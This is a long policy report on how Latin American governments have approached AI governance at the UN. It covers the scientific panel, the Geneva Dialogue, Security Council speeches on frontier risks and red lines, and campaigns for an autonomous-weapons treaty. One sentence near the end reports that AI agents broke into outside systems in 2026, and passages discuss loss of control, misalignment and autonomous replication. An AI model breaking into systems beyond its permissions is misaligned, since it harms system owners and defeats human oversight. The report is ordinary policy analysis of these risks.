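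- El Salvador, speaking with Estonia as co-chairs of the Dialogue, said the appointments would help the UN to base cooperation on evidence.
- Costa Rica joined a statement by Spain, whose delegate said that AI requires governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

Argentina neither voted against the panel nor abstained. Milei's government could have joined Paraguay in openly siding with the United States against a UN body on AI, but it did not. If its absence from the vote was deliberate, it might have been a quieter form of disapproval, but many delegations miss votes for ordinary reasons.

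### Who sits on the panel

The Secretary-General chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tanner and colleagues report that the members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, so at least one is from Latin America or the Caribbean. Neither these two sources nor the UN's account of the vote gives the names or fields of the region's members.

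The members' names would help in judging whether the panel has the expertise to study, for instance, how models perform in Spanish and Portuguese. They would be less useful for judging governments' positions. A Brazilian computer scientist on the panel does not represent Brazil, even if the Brazilian government nominated her, and her agreement with a finding on loss of control over AI would not commit the government to it.

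The members chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio had coordinated the *International AI Safety Report*. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### The preliminary report

The panel published its first findings in early July 2026, days before the Geneva meeting. The Spanish version is the United Nations' *Informe preliminar del Panel Científico Internacional Independiente sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The report covers seven broad areas, including the science of AI, economics, security, human rights, culture and management.

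According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, or growing three to eight times a year, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to regulate AI but may get clear evidence too late to act on it. The panel faces the same problem, because its annual report may describe systems that developers have already replaced.

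This is close to frontier-safety language. The panel addressed more than bias and unequal access, and its finding about control concerns the same gap that worried ministers in Seoul. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants noted that the report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. They also said that both it and the *International AI Safety Report* raised concerns about biosecurity and identified gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio had a leading role in both reports.

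The panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves about 10% for the rest of the world, including all of Latin America.

The panel also attributes the AI divide to countries' unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as to unequal access. That capacity includes infrastructure, trained people and a public service able to govern the technology. This is a more demanding standard than the usual measures, which count how many people use AI. In Geneva, for example, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South. A country could close that gap with imported chatbots and still have no say in their design or testing.

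Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. The Assembly had in any case told the panel not to be prescriptive. As a result, a government can welcome the report without taking a position on tests, thresholds or a pause in development.

### Is the panel independent?

On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published a critique in Tech Policy Press, an online publication. Its title, as Tanner and colleagues list it, states the conclusion that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

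The Assembly's design for the panel raises concerns. Governments can nominate candidates and also appoint the final list. The Secretary-General, who chose the names, also campaigns for particular AI policies. The disclosure rules help, but Ukraine's complaint shows that disclosing a connection with a state-owned bank would not settle whether the person should serve. Before the panel started work, Britain asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. That was sensible, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a finding reflects the evidence or a bargain among the members.

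Some governments also press the panel to support a particular agenda. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The G77 asked for impartial advice "aimed at ensuring" fair and inclusive access to AI, which assumes the goal before the panel has looked at the evidence. Latin American governments share in that request through the group. Developing countries could reasonably argue for a say in which subjects the panel studies, since every research agenda reflects somebody's priorities and a panel dominated by questions from California would be no more neutral. But that argument does not justify deciding in advance what the panel should find.

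None of these concerns is evidence that the findings on computing power or control are wrong. The panel reviews published research, so other specialists can check its sources.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The Assembly had invited all 193 member states to the first Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues describe all of them as taking part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all. Far more countries attended than had endorsed the outcome of any AI summit, and Latin American governments could attend without being chosen by a host.

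El Salvador had played little part in AI diplomacy until then. It sponsored neither of the Assembly's AI resolutions in 2024 and is listed under only one summit text, the region's own Santiago Declaration. The Assembly's president chose its ambassador, Egriselda López, and Estonia's, Rein Tammsaar, to run the meeting and the six months of consultations before it.

López opened the meeting by calling for a balance between innovation and responsibility and between opportunity and risk, according to the UN transcript *Setting the Scene*. She added that taking part effectively requires much more than being in the room, including skills, infrastructure, finance and institutions. Tammsaar put more weight on protection. He asked for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight" in remarks that the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published before the meeting. Because López was speaking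 as a chair, her words are only weak evidence of the Salvadoran government's priorities.

Secretary-General António Guterres used the strongest language on safety in the opening session. He warned that AI systems were making choices with less and less human oversight, and he asked governments to agree on "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate their risks. He also called for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries.

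### What the region's governments said

Uruguay again spoke for the G77 and China. In its Geneva speech, published as the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary finance to pay for it, a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. It wanted support to go to universities, regulators and research centres as well as training courses, and it warned that the next divide would be over "the capacity to shape technology".

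Near the end of the speech, Uruguay recognised the importance of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including human oversight and safeguards against bias. It then added that countries need concrete support to put these principles into practice. This is a fair point about poorer regulators, but the passage again discusses safety only in general terms and doesn't mention severe harm.

Speaking for a group of about 130 countries, Uruguay told the meeting that the panel's report confirmed "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries", and cited its findings on concentrated computing power and unequal capacity to govern. It left out the finding that methods of control are falling behind. The group used only the findings that supported its existing requests. This may reflect slow drafting more than a decision to ignore the danger, since a group that large tends to repeat positions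 it has already agreed on, especially within days of a report's publication.

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, gave one of the Kast government's first accounts of its AI policy at an international meeting. According to *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a United Nations transcript of the second day, she described AI as critical infrastructure and presented Chile as a reliable partner with 95% connectivity, plentiful renewable energy and critical minerals. She cited the driverless machinery in Chile's northern mines as an example of AI in use.

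She proposed that the other governments treat education as a continuous process with an emphasis on technical training, adopt recognised standards and certifications such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and promote open data. She also suggested an international network of sandboxes, in which developers could test AI systems under common rules. Such a network could in principle be used to test models for dangerous capabilities, but she presented it as a way to make experiments easier.

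Lincolao wanted governance "not born out of fear but out of knowledge". This could be a criticism of governments that start from catastrophic risk, or equally a request for evidence, made at a meeting that had just received a scientific report. Her emphasis shows the change from the previous government more clearly. Etcheverry, one of Boric's science ministers, had usually described Chile's AI diplomacy in terms of ethics, while Lincolao talked mainly about productivity and investment. Neither minister is known to have publicly discussed loss of control over AI.

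| Speaker | On safety | On the AI divide |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, for the G77 and China | General support for safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, with help for countries to implement them | The main subject, including computing power, data, energy, skills, finance and technology transfer |
| Chile | Standards, certification and shared sandboxes | Technical education and open data, so that AI distributes opportunities instead of concentrating power |
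| El Salvador, as co-chair | A balance between opportunity and risk | Skills, infrastructure, finance and institutions as conditions for taking part |

Some governments outside the region were more specific. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. Indonesia summed up its position as "capacity before compliance", which suggests that developing countries should get help before they are expected to follow rules. Uruguay's statement was softer, asking for support alongside the principles rather than before them.

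No national statements from Brazil, Mexico, Colombia or Costa Rica at the Dialogue have been found, but this is not evidence that the four governments were indifferent. They may well have spoken on the first day, or at the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The government segment on the second day also ran out of time, and the chairs apologised to delegations that had not spoken. They had earlier invited governments to submit statements by email.

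Brazil did take a small practical step on capacity-building. Senegal's telecommunications minister, speaking for a UN-supported network of AI training and research centres, named Brazil among the participating countries, the only one he mentioned from Latin America. By then, according to Guterres, more than 20 governments had nominated centres.

### The divide within Latin America

Talk of an AI divide between rich and poor countries can hide large differences within Latin America. A regional position paper for the Dialogue, published by Globethics (2026), a Geneva-based ethics organisation, cites an index that rates countries on AI and democratic values. Uruguay scores 10, Argentina 9, and Brazil, Chile and Peru 8, but Ecuador scores only 4.5 and Venezuela 3. These scores suggest that a single programme of support would suit some of these governments much better than others, although the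 index does not measure whether a government can test a frontier model.

The paper describes a workforce with more training in basic AI literacy than in specialised frontier skills, and says the region has little representation in the bodies that set technical standards. This affects safety as well as development, because a government without a seat on a standards body has little influence over what safety tests measure.

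A speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank proposed in Geneva that the governments of Latin America and the Caribbean deal with this together, saying that technological sovereignty for the region is about coordinating and "not about doing everything alone". A joint effort would be cheaper than 20 separate national ones, though the bank has an interest in the idea because it finances regional projects. The proposal also depends on cooperation between governments that disagree about much else, as the vote on the panel had just shown.

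### What the consultations can show about the region

The consultations before the Dialogue drew over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues add that transparency, accountability and human oversight scored highly.

This is consistent with what Uruguay said for the G77, and most Latin American governments probably followed the same pattern. But the published result combines governments from every region, so it does not show how many Latin American governments replied or how they ranked the subjects. Mexico or Chile, for example, could have put safety first even if the majority chose capacity-building.

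The meaning of the ranking is also uncertain. The Dialogue's category was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which covers faulty medical software as well as systems that evade human control. So a company or charity that put it first was not necessarily thinking of catastrophe. A government may rank capacity-building first because it hopes to get that from the UN, while expecting the United States, China or the developers to deal with the most dangerous models.

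The difference between governments and the other groups still matters because governments will negotiate the next text. According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), co-chairs López and Tammsaar found four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise for development when weighed against its risks, the need to close divides in capacity, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes but not a separate area of convergence, perhaps because the co-chairs heard too much disagreement or too little detail about it.

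The second Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will have another report from the panel and will be responsible for finding common understandings among governments. Latin American delegations will then have a text in which they can ask for those understandings to cover control of advanced systems as well as access to them.

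## What governments said in the Security Council and the General Assembly debate

When Uruguay spoke in Geneva for about 130 countries, it could only say what the whole group had agreed on. Security Council records are better evidence of what each government thinks, because governments mostly speak for themselves there. Guatemala, which had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul ministers' statement, used the clearest language on frontier safety in the Council. Brazil and Ecuador had also named severe dangers there in July 2023, before the first AI summit.

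Brazil and Ecuador held the region's two seats at that first debate, Ecuador and Guyana held them in December 2024, and Guyana and Panama held them in September 2025. Panama and Colombia held them in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council.

Presidents also speak each September in the General Assembly's general debate, where they choose their own subjects. The Security Council's records do not cover those speeches, so they cannot show whether any of the region's presidents used them to warn of catastrophe or call AI regulation harmful.

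### July 2023: Brazil and Ecuador

Britain chaired the first debate, about three and a half months before it hosted the Bletchley summit. According to the United Nations record, Yi Zeng, an invited expert, told members that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He said this was because nobody had found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. Brazil and Ecuador spoke after him, so neither was the first to raise extreme risk, though delegations usually write most of a speech in advance.

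Brazil's representative, França Danese, opened with a paragraph on AI's promise and dangers, then revealed that ChatGPT had written all of it. He used this to argue for humility, saying that even Brazil's best researchers could not yet assess the full scale of what AI would bring. The ChatGPT paragraph contained the speech's only mention of inequality, which Brazil made central to its G20 presidency a year later.

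Most of his own argument was that it would be "premature" to see AI primarily as a matter of peace and security. He said that developers had built it mostly for civilian use and that its peaceful uses would probably affect societies most.

He was much more worried about weapons of mass destruction, and asked for a "very stern warning" about combining them with AI. He said Brazil was alarmed by the news that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. He also warned against linking AI to nuclear weapons, "at the risk of our common future".

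Speaking in its own name, Brazil came close to frontier-safety language in the passage on chemicals and pathogens. França Danese may have meant specialised scientific software rather than general-purpose models, but the Bletchley Declaration also covers some narrow systems with harmful capabilities. He did not say that AI might escape human control. He mentioned human oversight as a way to avoid bias and errors, and as a requirement for weapons.

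Brazil had already raised the Bletchley Declaration's concern with biotechnology in public, so it probably did not sign only for the paragraphs on development. It had also described the danger to the Council before it chaired the G20 or BRICS, so those groups' later texts look more like a choice of subject than a sign that Brazil was unaware of the danger.

Ecuador's representative, Pérez Loose, went further on loss of control. He raised what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which he described as how to ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He compared it with the questions that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced, and called it the challenge ahead.

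He also called the "robotization of conflicts", meaning the growing use of machines in war, an existential challenge. A reader searching the record for "existential" could easily mistake this for a warning about human extinction through uncontrolled AI. The passage on alignment is better evidence of that concern, although it is only a few sentences long and he proposed no specific remedy.

Ecuador wanted a legally binding international framework for AI because it considered ethical principles necessary but insufficient. Pérez Loose cited a wide range of risks, including terrorist use, discrimination, mass surveillance and weapons that act without enough human control. It is unclear how many of these risks the framework would cover, or whether it would apply to the companies developing the most capable models.

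At the same meeting, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that if credible evidence emerged of an existential risk from AI, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. Ecuador asked for binding rules without waiting for such evidence, but said less about what would justify them.

### December 2024: Ecuador and Guyana

The United States chaired the next meeting, on 19 December 2024, where the experts gave a different message. According to the United Nations record, computer scientist Yann LeCun told members that there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk. He expected machines to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, but to remain under human control.

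Ecuador, now under a new president, Daniel Noboa, sent its foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld. Unlike Ecuador's earlier speech, hers did not mention alignment. She warned of "uncontrolled development" of AI, meaning development without adequate regulation or respect for human rights, rather than loss of control as such. She feared this could lead to instability, concentrated power, geopolitical tension and weaker democracy. She added that terrorists and criminals might use AI to recruit people, coordinate their activities or incite violence.

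Two of her ideas could nonetheless help with frontier safety. She was interested in a scientific panel that would report on what AI can do and make evidence-based forecasts. She also said that geopolitical conflict should not prevent the eventual creation of an international regulatory body for the "physical products" that make up AI, presumably chips and other hardware. Controlling hardware is one way to limit who can train the most powerful models, but she did not explain what the body would do. She might have wanted it to ensure fair access to chips, which would be nearly the opposite of limiting who can train models.

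Sommerfeld spent about as much of her speech on development as on any danger. She asked for universal and secure internet access so that the Global South could adopt AI, and wanted governments to prevent misuse without restricting innovation.

Guyana, an English-speaking country that belongs to the UN's Latin American and Caribbean group, focused on war. Its representative, Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, described drone attacks on civilians, weapons that select their own targets, and AI-piloted jets that had outperformed human pilots in simulations. On development, she mainly asked for a global AI fund, which she thought small developing states would need most. She did not mention loss of control over AI systems other than weapons, or the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

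There is little evidence that LeCun caused the change in tone since 2023. South Korea told the same meeting that threats could come from AI "being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it, so a government that wanted to raise loss of control could do so. Ecuador's minister may have had other priorities.

Guyana also spoke at an informal Council meeting on safe and trustworthy AI, probably the one that Greece, France and South Korea organised in April 2025. *Statement by Ms. Neishanta Benn* is brief and general. It says that AI holds "significant risks" as well as potential for sustainable development, and that governments should mitigate the risks and harness the potential.

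### September 2025: the call for red lines reaches the Council

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired an open Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, which continued the next day. Because it was open, Guatemala and Ecuador could speak along with the region's two Council members.

Yoshua Bengio briefed the meeting on the first day. He told members that he and about 200 others, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, had called that week for international red lines, limits that no AI developer or user should cross. He named three main risks: concentration of power, malicious use, and misalignment, which at its extreme could put advanced AI beyond human control. His speech and the others from that day are in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript that may contain wording errors.

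Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, spoke on the second day. He said that the Council could consider establishing red lines for AI development that threatened peace and security, and gave three examples, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the transcript of the resumed debate:

- recursive self-improvement, where an AI system improves itself or helps to build a better successor, which then does the same;
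- autonomous replication, where a system copies itself;
- assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction.

Martínez did not mention the experts' call, but the timing and the phrase "red lines" make a connection likely. Either way, Guatemala supported the call's central idea within days, in the Security Council, which can adopt binding decisions. Other governments from the region may have taken up the idea later in the debate.

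Guatemala's proposal is much more specific than anything Brazil or Ecuador had said in 2023. Two of its three examples also appear in the Seoul ministers' statement, where Chile and Mexico accepted them as possible severe risks, and the third, self-improvement, is new. Guatemala also went beyond describing the risks. A red line implies that developers must not do something, while the Seoul ministers had only planned to work out where risks become severe.

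Martínez, however, said only that the Council "could consider" red lines, and he did not say who would check whether developers kept to them. The first example would be especially difficult to define, though replication would be easier to test for. Bengio had told the meeting that companies were starting to use AI to advance AI research. An engineer who uses one model to help write code for the next is already doing a mild form of what Guatemala wanted to limit, so a rule would have to specify how much human involvement is enough.

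Resolution 1540, the Security Council's rule on weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors, is a possible model for the third example. Morocco suggested that the Council deal with AI in the hands of terrorists in much the same way, and the Seoul ministers also cited the resolution. A similar rule for AI could oblige governments to stop companies in their territory from releasing models that help people make weapons of mass destruction, but it would do much less about a system that replicates without anyone intending it to.

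Most of Guatemala's speech was about military AI, including human control over nuclear weapons and support for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Martínez used the phrase "loss of control" to refer to AI in weapons, so the evidence that Guatemala accepted frontier risk as a subject is his list of red lines.

### Panama, Guyana and Ecuador at the same debate

Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, said that the companies developing and operating large-scale models bore a great global responsibility and could not go on escaping public scrutiny. He called the lack of regulation a "systemic risk" and asked for independent audits of AI systems and an international regulatory framework that would guarantee transparency, equal access and effective human control.

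The audits of large models that Martínez-Acha requested resemble the external evaluations that ministers had supported in Seoul. Such audits could reveal dangerous capabilities, but he did not say what the auditors should look for. He strongly supported regulating frontier AI companies, though he said less about which dangers the regulation should prevent. The misuse he described in most detail was disinformation, cyberattacks, and extremists' use of social media and video games to find recruits.

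Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, Panama asked in the Council for firmer rules than either summit's declaration contained. Its name is missing from the lists for both declarations, but that does not mean it opposed international AI governance or had no interest in it.

Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, included weapons of mass destruction in a list of possible misuses of AI, but did not explain how AI would contribute to them. He gave more attention to autonomous weapons, which he said were cheap and easy enough for armed groups to produce. He was the only speaker from the region to say that parties to conflicts were using AI to evade the Council's sanctions. On development, he described an AI policy roadmap that Caribbean countries were working on so that they could help shape the technology as well as prepare for it.

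Ecuador had left the Council by then, but Sommerfeld spoke on the second day. She said it was relevant to address "the concept of frontier AI", an unusually direct use of the term for a minister from the region. She connected it with the danger of an arms race between states. This is a serious risk, and competition might well lead developers to neglect safety, but she did not make that argument or return to the alignment problem. She spoke at more length about inequality, noting that advances in AI remained concentrated in a few countries and companies. She asked for technology transfer and training, particularly for young people and women.

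Over its three speeches, Ecuador moved away from the subject of loss of control, even though wider discussion of it was growing. A different speaker gave the first speech, under a different government, so the shift may not reflect a deliberate change of policy. Ecuador supported binding rules more consistently, but by 2025 it was asking for them mainly in the military field.

### Is the Council the right place for AI?

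The Council can bind all UN members, which the General Assembly generally cannot do. But five of its 15 members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a decision. The region's governments gave different accounts of what it should do:

| Government | Role for the Council | Role for other bodies or agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | Stay vigilant and respond to incidents involving AI | The General Assembly as the best place for long-term discussion, and an open UN working group for digital security |
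| Ecuador, 2023 to 2025 | Take technology into account in preventing conflict and keeping the peace | A binding international framework |
| Guyana, 2024 and 2025 | Pay attention to AI governance, and use AI to monitor sanctions and ceasefires | The Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, to which the Council could contribute |
| Panama, 2025 | Promote international standards and audits | An international regulatory framework, with the panel and the Dialogue providing evidence and participation |
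| Guatemala, 2025 | Follow scientific advances and consider red lines | International agreements on military AI and on advances that could upset the strategic balance |

Brazil had the most doubts about discussing AI in the Security Council. Its representative, França Danese, warned against "overly securitizing" AI by concentrating discussion there, and preferred the General Assembly because every state belongs to it. Ghana made much the same point in 2023. Brazil has long sought a permanent seat on the Council, so its position was not hostility to the Council itself.

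Russia made an argument similar to Brazil's in 2024 and 2025, when it said the Council was the wrong platform and rules on military AI were premature. It also complained that the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris meetings had excluded most developing countries. But unlike Russia, Brazil wanted to move quickly on rules for autonomous weapons, and it had signed the Bletchley and Paris texts that Russia dismissed.

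Brazil's argument is strong for most AI policy. The fifteen members of the Security Council should not decide how the other 178 UN members use AI in schools or hospitals. A government that fears exclusion from the technology has reason to worry when powerful states describe it as a threat, because security rules aimed at terrorists could also prevent a university in Quito from buying chips. India said in 2025 that countries should avoid stigmatising technologies and restricting access to them for development.

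The argument is weaker for the kind of danger Guatemala described. A model that helps people make a pathogen is a security problem even if its developer built it for civilian use. An Assembly resolution could only ask governments to prevent such misuse. The Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue also cannot deal with military AI, while the Council can consider civilian and military dangers together.

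The veto limits what Guatemala could achieve, however. The United States and China have the leading developers, and either could veto a red line that constrained its own companies. If both accepted one, it would carry far more weight than a summit declaration. Bengio pointed out that countries which distrust each other would also need technical means to verify an agreement, and that researchers were still working on them. Small states such as Guatemala could put the idea on the agenda, but they could not make the two countries agree or provide the means of verification.

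None of the region's Council members argued at these three meetings that AI regulation would be harmful. Sommerfeld came closest when she said she wanted to protect innovation, but she also called for more international rules in the same speech. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates, then also an elected member, said in the 2023 debate that overregulation could hold back innovation in emerging countries.

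All of these speeches came before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, so they don't show how the region's governments reacted. Brazil had already asked for the Council to be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, though it preferred the Assembly for everything else. Panama still had its Council seat when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic came to speak there in September 2026. A year earlier, it had asked for public scrutiny of companies like theirs.

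## Autonomous weapons: the region's call for a treaty

In the Security Council, several of the region's governments spent more time on weapons that choose their own targets than on frontier models. They have asked for binding international law on these weapons since before the first AI summit. In February 2023, governments from across Latin America and the Caribbean met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiation of a treaty. By the end of November 2026, negotiations had not begun.

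### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, when or where. A drone whose operator picks each target from a screen is therefore not an autonomous weapon, however advanced.

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report that collects governments' views, describes this two-tier approach. The treaty would ban weapons that work entirely outside human control and weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for example because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians or their effects are unpredictable. Several governments would also ban weapons designed to target people. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous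 weapons by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by requiring tests, training and a way to switch the weapon off.

Such a treaty would almost certainly ban a drone that circled a city for days and attacked anyone who seemed to be carrying a rifle. It would probably still allow, with conditions, a ship's gun that shot down incoming missiles for a few minutes in an empty stretch of sea.

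Supporters call the aim of both tiers "meaningful human control". Austria, one of the treaty's main advocates, says this requires an operator who understands the weapon, has assessed the situation and can foresee the effects of an attack. Some governments reject the phrase because they doubt a single standard can fit every weapon.

The main objection to a treaty is that international humanitarian law, the law of war, already requires armed forces to distinguish between civilians and combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. But a commander who doesn't know where or when an autonomous weapon will attack can hardly judge whether the harm to civilians would be disproportionate, so it is reasonable to want more specific rules. Costa Rica adds that it may be unclear who is responsible when such a weapon kills unlawfully.

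Governments also disagree about scope. China wants to agree on definitions first and to cover only "lethal" systems. Costa Rica objects to that word because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, not on its design. Several governments want to exclude certain air and missile defence systems, which armed forces have used for decades without legal controversy.

### Two places to negotiate

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has held most of these discussions. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations and decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support.

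The other forum is the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority to pass but are not binding. Its First Committee deals with disarmament. The Assembly can ask for reports, hold consultations and launch treaty negotiations, as it did for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

Negotiating within the Convention offers a better chance of winning military powers' support, but negotiating elsewhere could be faster. In its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General, Argentina called the Convention the appropriate forum partly because it includes the states with the most advanced technology. In the Just Security article *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch argue that the Convention has become a "convenient talk shop" and that like-minded states could agree on a strong treaty elsewhere in 15 months or less. The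 bans they cite, on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, show that this can work. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a ban that the main producers ignored would protect fewer people.

### The Belén Communiqué

Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held the conference on 23 and 24 February 2023. Its outcome was the Belén Communiqué, named after the town where the delegates agreed on it. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, notes that the meeting also brought in Caribbean states that were not represented in the Convention.

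Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported in *Significant act of political leadership* (2023) that 33 states joined the Communiqué, which would be every country in Latin America and the Caribbean. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) gives the same total but names only 29 participating states from the region, omitting Nicaragua, Dominica, Grenada, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These four may have agreed without attending, since diplomats had held consultations in New York and Geneva beforehand. The Communiqué refers only to "the delegates" of the region and has no list of signatories, so the evidence that these four joined is weaker than it is for the rest.

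In the Communiqué, the delegates call it "paramount" to maintain meaningful human control, to prevent further dehumanisation of war and to keep individuals and states accountable. They say that new prohibitions and regulations are urgently needed, and they agree on four further steps:

1. to work together for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument on autonomy in weapons;
2. to take an active part and develop common positions;
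3. to cooperate with international organisations, civil society and academics;
4. to keep discussing recommendations for the Convention and "other multilateral forums".

The Communiqué is not binding either, and the delegates did not define an autonomous weapon, say which ones to ban, set a deadline or choose a forum. The mention of other forums was still important because it let governments that had lost patience with the Convention work elsewhere without breaking with their neighbours.

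At Belén, the region's governments wanted legally binding prohibitions on autonomous weapons, which goes well beyond anything governments have endorsed at an AI summit. At Bletchley, governments resolved to act on frontier risks "as appropriate", and in Seoul ministers stated an ambition to develop proposals on thresholds. Governments did not ask for a treaty at either summit, or later in Paris or New Delhi.

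A month later, the leaders of 22 Ibero-American countries, which include Spain, Portugal and Andorra, issued a similar text at the Ibero-American Summit in Santo Domingo, the *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023). In the Spanish version, they want to promote "la negociación" of a binding instrument. The UN's English translation adds the word "urgent". The leaders kept the goal but were less insistent about timing, perhaps because they had to agree on a text with European governments.

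Other regional bodies followed in 2023. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also wants a treaty, lists resolutions by the Organization of American States and the Central American Parliament, and a communiqué by the Central American Integration System. In September the Caribbean Community adopted the most specific text. Its members want to ban weapons that people cannot predict or control, and any designed to use force against people, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023).

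### Draft treaties and joint statements

The region's work in Geneva began before Belén. In 2021, Brazil, Chile and Mexico spoke jointly in the expert group, according to a list of statements kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation. In July 2022, 13 states proposed a sixth protocol to the Convention. Eight of them were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined later, and the sponsors presented a revised draft in May 2023.

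Under the draft protocol, states would ban autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. They would have to ensure that people could oversee, interrupt and deactivate any other autonomous weapon and limit its targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. The sponsors also want rigorous testing and limits on the complexity of data processing, so that operators can understand and predict what a weapon will do. Regular reviews would allow states to update the rules as technology changes.

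In September 2025, Brazil read out a joint statement on behalf of 39 parties to the Convention about the expert group's draft (Brazil, *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). Twelve of the 39 were Latin American: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. Three observer states also joined the statement. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states, 66 of them parties, had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

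Brazil's statement does not name Argentina, Bolivia, Cuba, Honduras, Nicaragua, Paraguay or Venezuela, but their absence does not amount to opposition. In 2024 Cuba called for the urgent adoption of a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones, including drones. This was a broader proposal than most of the 39 had made.

### The yearly votes in New York

Costa Rica belonged to the core group of states behind the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, in 2023. The Assembly has adopted one every year since, by large majorities:

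| Year | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Approved | 152 in favour |
| 2024 | 161 in favour, 3 against, 13 abstentions | 166 in favour |
| 2025 | 156 in favour, 5 against, 8 abstentions | 164 in favour, 6 against, 7 abstentions |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Vote pending |

The General Assembly vote totals for 2023 and 2024 come from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and the 2025 totals come from the official record of the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

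The resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged talks in New York that were open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan, then chair of the First Committee, was among the opening speakers at the talks in May 2025. That autumn, governments called on the Convention's members to complete their draft with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

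These totals do not show how each Latin American government voted. Only 13 states worldwide voted against or abstained in the Assembly in December 2025, but one or two from the region could have been among them.

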